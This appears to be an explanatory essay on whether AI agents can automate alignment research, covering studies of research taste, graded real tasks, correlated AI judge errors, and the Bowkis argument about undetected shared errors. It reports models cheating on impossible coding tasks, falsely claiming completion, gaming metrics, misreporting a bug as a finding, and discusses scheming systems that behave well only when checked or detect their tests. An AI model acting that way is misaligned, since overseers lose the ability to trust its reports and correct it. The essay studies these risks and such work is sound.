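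Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, with a margin of about ten points either way, and the others scored close to chance. If all 19 had guessed independently, the top score would also be about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time. But both comparisons use the same 92 pairs, so they are not independent evidence.

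Fable 5 also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter of the other 18 right, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues think this happened because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them, like the human raters, not to. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Some models' stated probabilities also shifted by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

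A reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made a serious effort. The researchers spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and apparently had no web search. The criticism is fair, and both might have done better with more effort. But Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically as models get better at other work.

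Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a researcher liked. A model trained this way might learn to please ten reviewers without learning what makes a proposal good.

### Real research tasks, graded by hand

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected every piece of their work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

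Research can score well on a list of criteria even when its main finding is wrong. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when the limit had caused them. Someone grading the code, the charts and the clarity of the writing might still award most of the points. An expert could detect the problem by asking what the missing answers had in common.

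Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones, much as Kosmos did better at analysis than interpretation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so an overseer who relied on that index would have expected work of similar quality.

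In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and were poor at identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a serious weakness in a system meant to check research, because a second copy of the model may approve a report for the same reasons that the first copy wrote it.

These tests are much closer to real work than exam questions are, and people graded the finished product. But there are few of them, and they reflect one organisation's standards. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes sense if the aim is to find what they still can't do, but it makes the average understate how much of the staff's work AI can already do.

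### Alignment research with a score to improve

AI agents look much stronger when they can measure whether an idea works. In the study behind Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents try to fix ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. A benchmark measured each fault. The agents proposed training methods, tried them, looked at the scores and tried again.

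The agents reduced all ten faults without making the models less capable. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap Anthropic was measuring, and the human researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents off with human ideas brought no improvement.

The agents could test and revise many methods, while people had a working day at most, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents' individual ideas were better than people's. But an overseer who wants a fault fixed may not care whether the fix came from insight or persistence, as long as the measurement is sound.

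When agents try many methods, the best one may score well by luck. If 100 methods have no effect and random variation typically shifts each score by two points, the best will appear to help by about five points. A new test would expose this, because the method would need to get lucky again. Anthropic ran such tests and reports that the best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results make luck an unlikely explanation, but they can't rule out forms of deception that none of the tests measure.

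Wen, Qiu and colleagues had already found in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers at another measurable problem, which was to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Together with TASTE, these results suggest that current AI systems are better at improving a safety measure than at deciding which safety research to do. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't measure the size of that difference.

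Arcadia Impact's cases show that a score can be misleading when nobody checks how the agents earned it. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated brazenly, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. In other runs, the models pursued the metric in ways that missed the point of the task. A held-back test can catch cheating that works only on the original benchmark. But if the metric is a poor measure of what the researchers want to know, a second test built on the same misunderstanding will confirm the wrong result.

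## The argument that automated research will collect errors nobody notices

AI agents may one day do most of an AI company's safety research. In a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead the company to believe a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

The argument concerns a hypothetical company that uses each generation of AI agents to work out how to align the next one (make it act as its developers intend). The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor.

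### From fuzzy tasks to undetected errors

The argument starts from the premise that safety assessments depend on fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and watch what it does, so they have to test something else, such as whether it answers questions honestly. Then they have to judge how far the result applies to the system in real use. They also have to combine many such results and decide which research to do next.

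Bowkis and colleagues then claim that human judgement on many of these tasks is systematically flawed. Having several reviewers vote tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not a bias they all share. The paper's example is the aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light, without evidence for it. The example shows that a whole field can share a mistake, but it isn't evidence about safety research. In *TASTE*, safety researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better, which makes the task fuzzy but doesn't show that they share a bias. The freelancers who grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after researching them are a closer match for the premise, though they were answering questions about law and surgery. The premise is plausible, but we don't know how strongly it applies to safety research.

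If this argument is right, an agent trained on human approval will learn to make the mistakes its reviewers accept, and the same reviewers will then approve its research. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports of tests with impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. They admit that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

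### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

People also make errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI errors could be harder to spot, some with much better evidence than others.

Training on approval favours the errors that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this directly, though it used small models and hurried judges. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the argument, compares this in an interview with 80,000 Hours to a Go program that trains against one opponent of fixed strength. The program learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, then loses badly to a stronger player. Human researchers also learn what reviewers like, but they get far less feedback than a model does in training.

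There is also good evidence that AI systems share mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters usually fall between 0.1 and 0.3, although that range comes from earlier research on other questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All of these questions had known answers, so the results don't show how often AI systems share mistakes in open-ended research.

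OpenAI's 722 manuscripts showed that the volume of AI research is already a problem. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers may check less carefully when they have more to read. Larger collections of research also have more possible connections between studies to consider. Ten studies form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

There is less evidence that AI systems will make "alien" mistakes that people don't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". A model that sees the name could work out that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose that name, so a reviewer might not check for it. But strange mistakes can also be easier to notice, as when some AI judges approved a single colon as an answer.

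The most speculative reason is that aligning very powerful systems may require arguments that people can't follow. Lean can check a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, but a safety argument based on unfamiliar concepts might have no such checker.

### Ten sound studies and one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even when every study behind it is sound. Suppose each of ten studies produces a result that is three times as likely if a system is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent and the odds start out even, the combined odds that the system is safe are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. If all ten depend on the same assumption, so that they are either all right or all wrong, the last nine add nothing and the odds are 3 to 1.

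In Bowkis and colleagues' version, ten AI-written papers all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Most real collections of studies would fall between the two extremes, but even a small chance of a shared fault can remove most of the evidence. Suppose all ten studies use the same kind of test. If the test works, it gives a reassuring result 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% of the time for a scheming one, but there is a 1% chance that it is broken and always gives a reassuring result. Ten reassuring results then favour safety by only about 35 to 1. Ten more reassuring results would lower the odds to about 13 to 1, because a working test would probably have given at least one false alarm in twenty studies.

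Giving each AI study less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared errors. Ten studies that each count as only two-to-one evidence still combine to 1,024 to 1 if the overseer treats them as independent. The overseer needs to know what the studies have in common. A technique shared by two studies is easy to spot, but some connections appear only when the overseer considers three or more studies together. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

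The overseer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, but the overseer would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also mention a proposal from safety engineering to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities and the links between them, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. This would make the calculation more realistic, but the network can only include links that somebody has thought of.

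Debate and other methods that split up a task don't fully solve this either, because splitting helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. For example, one part of the assessment might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the new system. That question is still fuzzy, and experts may disagree about it.

The parts are also hard to put back together. In the original form of debate, they form a deductive argument, so the conclusion is true if every step is valid. In the example above, a judge could correctly confirm all ten three-to-one results and still wrongly accept odds of 59,049 to 1, because the mistake is in treating the studies as independent. Prover-estimator debate accounts for how subclaims depend on one another, but in this case both systems may be unaware of the fault the studies share.

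### Is research easier to judge than to do?

Leike thinks that evaluating research is easier than producing it, and that this applies to alignment research too. If it were not, people with good ideas would struggle to convince anyone else, and each researcher would have to arrive at those ideas independently. This is a good reason to think that researchers can often recognise a good idea once somebody explains it. But researchers can also convince one another of wrong ideas, as physicists did with the aether.

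Leike hopes to use AI for research whose flaws people could confirm once somebody pointed them out. He says a core difficulty is knowing whether a particular proposal qualifies. For example, if an AI critic objects that results from a small model may not hold for a larger one, the reviewer may agree without knowing how much that matters.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that people also judge research by how it was produced. A reviewer usually has good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to get things right. This matters because a check that catches honest mistakes may miss deliberately hidden ones. Overseers have less evidence that an AI system is trying to get things right, so they need to be better at judging the research itself. But Carlsmith notes that automated researchers would be very useful even if they only matched the best human experts,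 and their research would be easier to judge than superhuman research.

### Where trial and error can correct mistakes

Another objection is that science has always contained undetected errors and has still made progress, as when experiments ended belief in the aether. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated trials usually correct mistakes, but reply that alignment researchers lack a safe way to run the trials that matter most.

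Griffin develops this reply in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note on the trade-off between direct and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the result may not predict what happens in a person. Giving it to patients is a more direct test but could kill them. A developer who wants an AI system to make money can start with a virtual trading account and then move to a real one, where mistakes are costly but usually survivable. The most direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned is to deploy it, and there may be no second attempt if it isn't.

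The reply applies only to fields where serious mistakes can stay hidden until people act on the research, and where acting on it could cause irreversible harm.

| Field | What can expose a mistake | Can people try again? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein binding | A laboratory test | Yes |
| Making AI more capable | A benchmark or a failed training run | Usually |
| New drugs | Tests in cells, animals and then people | Usually, though patients may suffer |
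| Diet and lifespan | A trial lasting years | Yes, but slowly |
| Philosophy | Further argument | Yes, but no experiment settles the question |
| Aligning a superintelligent system | What it does after deployment | Perhaps not |

For most laboratory science, the reply is weak. An AI system that proposes a hundred useless proteins wastes money, but the laboratory finds out and can try others. Self-correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Undetected errors there could mislead people for years, but the harm would usually be reversible. Some research outside AI, such as work on a pathogen that could escape and start a pandemic, may be closer to alignment because an error could do irreversible harm.

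Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can judge it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Most science relies on experiments or mathematics and has a fairly good record of correcting itself. Conceptual research, such as philosophy or predicting the distant future, relies mainly on people's reasoning and has a much weaker record. Alignment research includes all three. Carlsmith would automate the experimental part first, then use it to develop better ways of judging the conceptual part.

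Alignment research also gets some safe feedback today. When current models cheat or lie, people often notice and can correct the problem, so each release partially tests the methods used to assess it. Such tests stop being safe once a system could do irreversible harm. If AI systems improve gradually, methods that worked on one generation have a better chance of working on the next. Griffin says people disagree about automated alignment partly because they disagree about how sudden the changes will be.

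### Will AI checkers keep up with AI authors?

As AI authors improve, AI checkers should improve too, which could keep undetected errors under control. How well this works depends on both the checkers' accuracy and how much their errors overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that combines the two. If two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept a share

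p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, 4% of false claims will be accepted by both if the models' errors are independent, and about 10% if the correlation is 0.36. Halving each model's error rate at the same correlation would reduce the 10% to about 4%, so better checkers can help a lot.

Choosing models from different families may help less. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using one method that reads a model's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another such method, pairs from different families both accepted a slightly larger share of false claims than same-family pairs did. When they used written answers,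 up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

More accurate models may also share more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Suppose better models each accept 5% of false claims instead of 20%, but the correlation between their errors rises from 0.36 to 0.6. About 3% of false claims would then get past both models, down from 10%, but the second model would miss 62% of the first one's errors, up from 49%. If the better models also had to judge ten times as many false claims, the number that got past both would roughly triple.

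This objection is therefore a reason to think any one study is less likely to contain an undetected error, but combining studies is still dangerous. Two excellent models that make the same assumption can approve all ten studies in the earlier example.

### Will skill on checkable tasks carry over?

AI companies can train models on mathematics and code, where checking is relatively easy, and hope that the skills transfer to fuzzy research. One reason to expect this is that models already write well, and writing is fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people are good at judging writing, so developers can train models on it directly. Developers can't do the same for tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

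A developer could instead train an agent on a related task, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it learns to design better tests. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent may only learn to predict the results of bad tests. Irving gives an older example of training that failed to transfer. DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without being racist, then trained it to write poetry. Sparrow still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write extremely racist poems.

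Newer models generalise better, and experiments with mathematical checkers have found partial transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Irving even expects AI systems to become good at fuzzy tasks soon after they master checkable ones, because companies keep gathering data on a wider range of work and training models against their own critiques. But he regrets how little data there is on how quickly models are improving at tasks that are hard to verify. An overseer could therefore have a very capable research agent without knowing which of its fuzzy judgements to trust.

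Carlsmith suggests training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still judge. If it does well, that is some evidence about how it will do on problems people can't judge. However, a scheming system could behave well only on the problems it knows people can check. Carlsmith also worries that training may transfer broadly only in much more powerful systems, which could be more likely to scheme.

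Irving has since co-founded Resolution, an organisation that plans to use AI for alignment theory partly because proofs provide a checkable reward. An AI could prove, for example, that a training method works in a simplified mathematical model. People would still have to judge whether the model resembles real training closely enough for the proof to matter.

### How to test the argument

If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI-written studies that pass expert review should fail later tests more often than comparable human studies that pass the same review. The difference should be larger for fuzzy tasks than for crisp ones. Failures should also be more correlated among studies by the same model than among studies by different human teams. People who combine many studies into one estimate would then be overconfident if they treated shared errors as independent. Finding many errors during review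 wouldn't confirm the argument, because it concerns the errors that reviewers miss.

Testing these predictions requires fuzzy tasks whose answers the experimenters know but the people or agents judging them don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that only experts can judge, or research completed after a model's training data ends. Experimenters could give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from a half-finished project, ask it to continue the work, and compare the result with what the human team did. Older models would be useful for experiments on transfer, because more research has appeared since their training data ended.

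To test whether agents can combine evidence, Bowkis and colleagues propose having them predict sets of related events. In an election, for example, polling errors in neighbouring regions often go in the same direction. An agent that gives sensible odds for each region but treats the regions as independent will be too confident about the overall result. Experimenters could also use tasks like this to test whether new forms of debate help non-experts.

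Another proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only those studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original research, and the first agent would score well if the predictions were accurate. People would have less to read and might more easily notice an assumption that the original studies share. But the new studies could repeat that assumption and still get a perfect score, because the score measures how well the predictions match the original conclusions.

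Bowkis and colleagues also want one team to have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses AI to look for them. In 2023, Leike proposed a similar test in which evaluators see either an original answer or one with an added flaw, and some get AI help. In an earlier experiment with summaries, AI critiques helped people find more flaws. Leike acknowledged that flaws people add on purpose may be easier to find than natural ones, so a team that catches every planted error could still miss the kind that worries Bowkis and colleagues.
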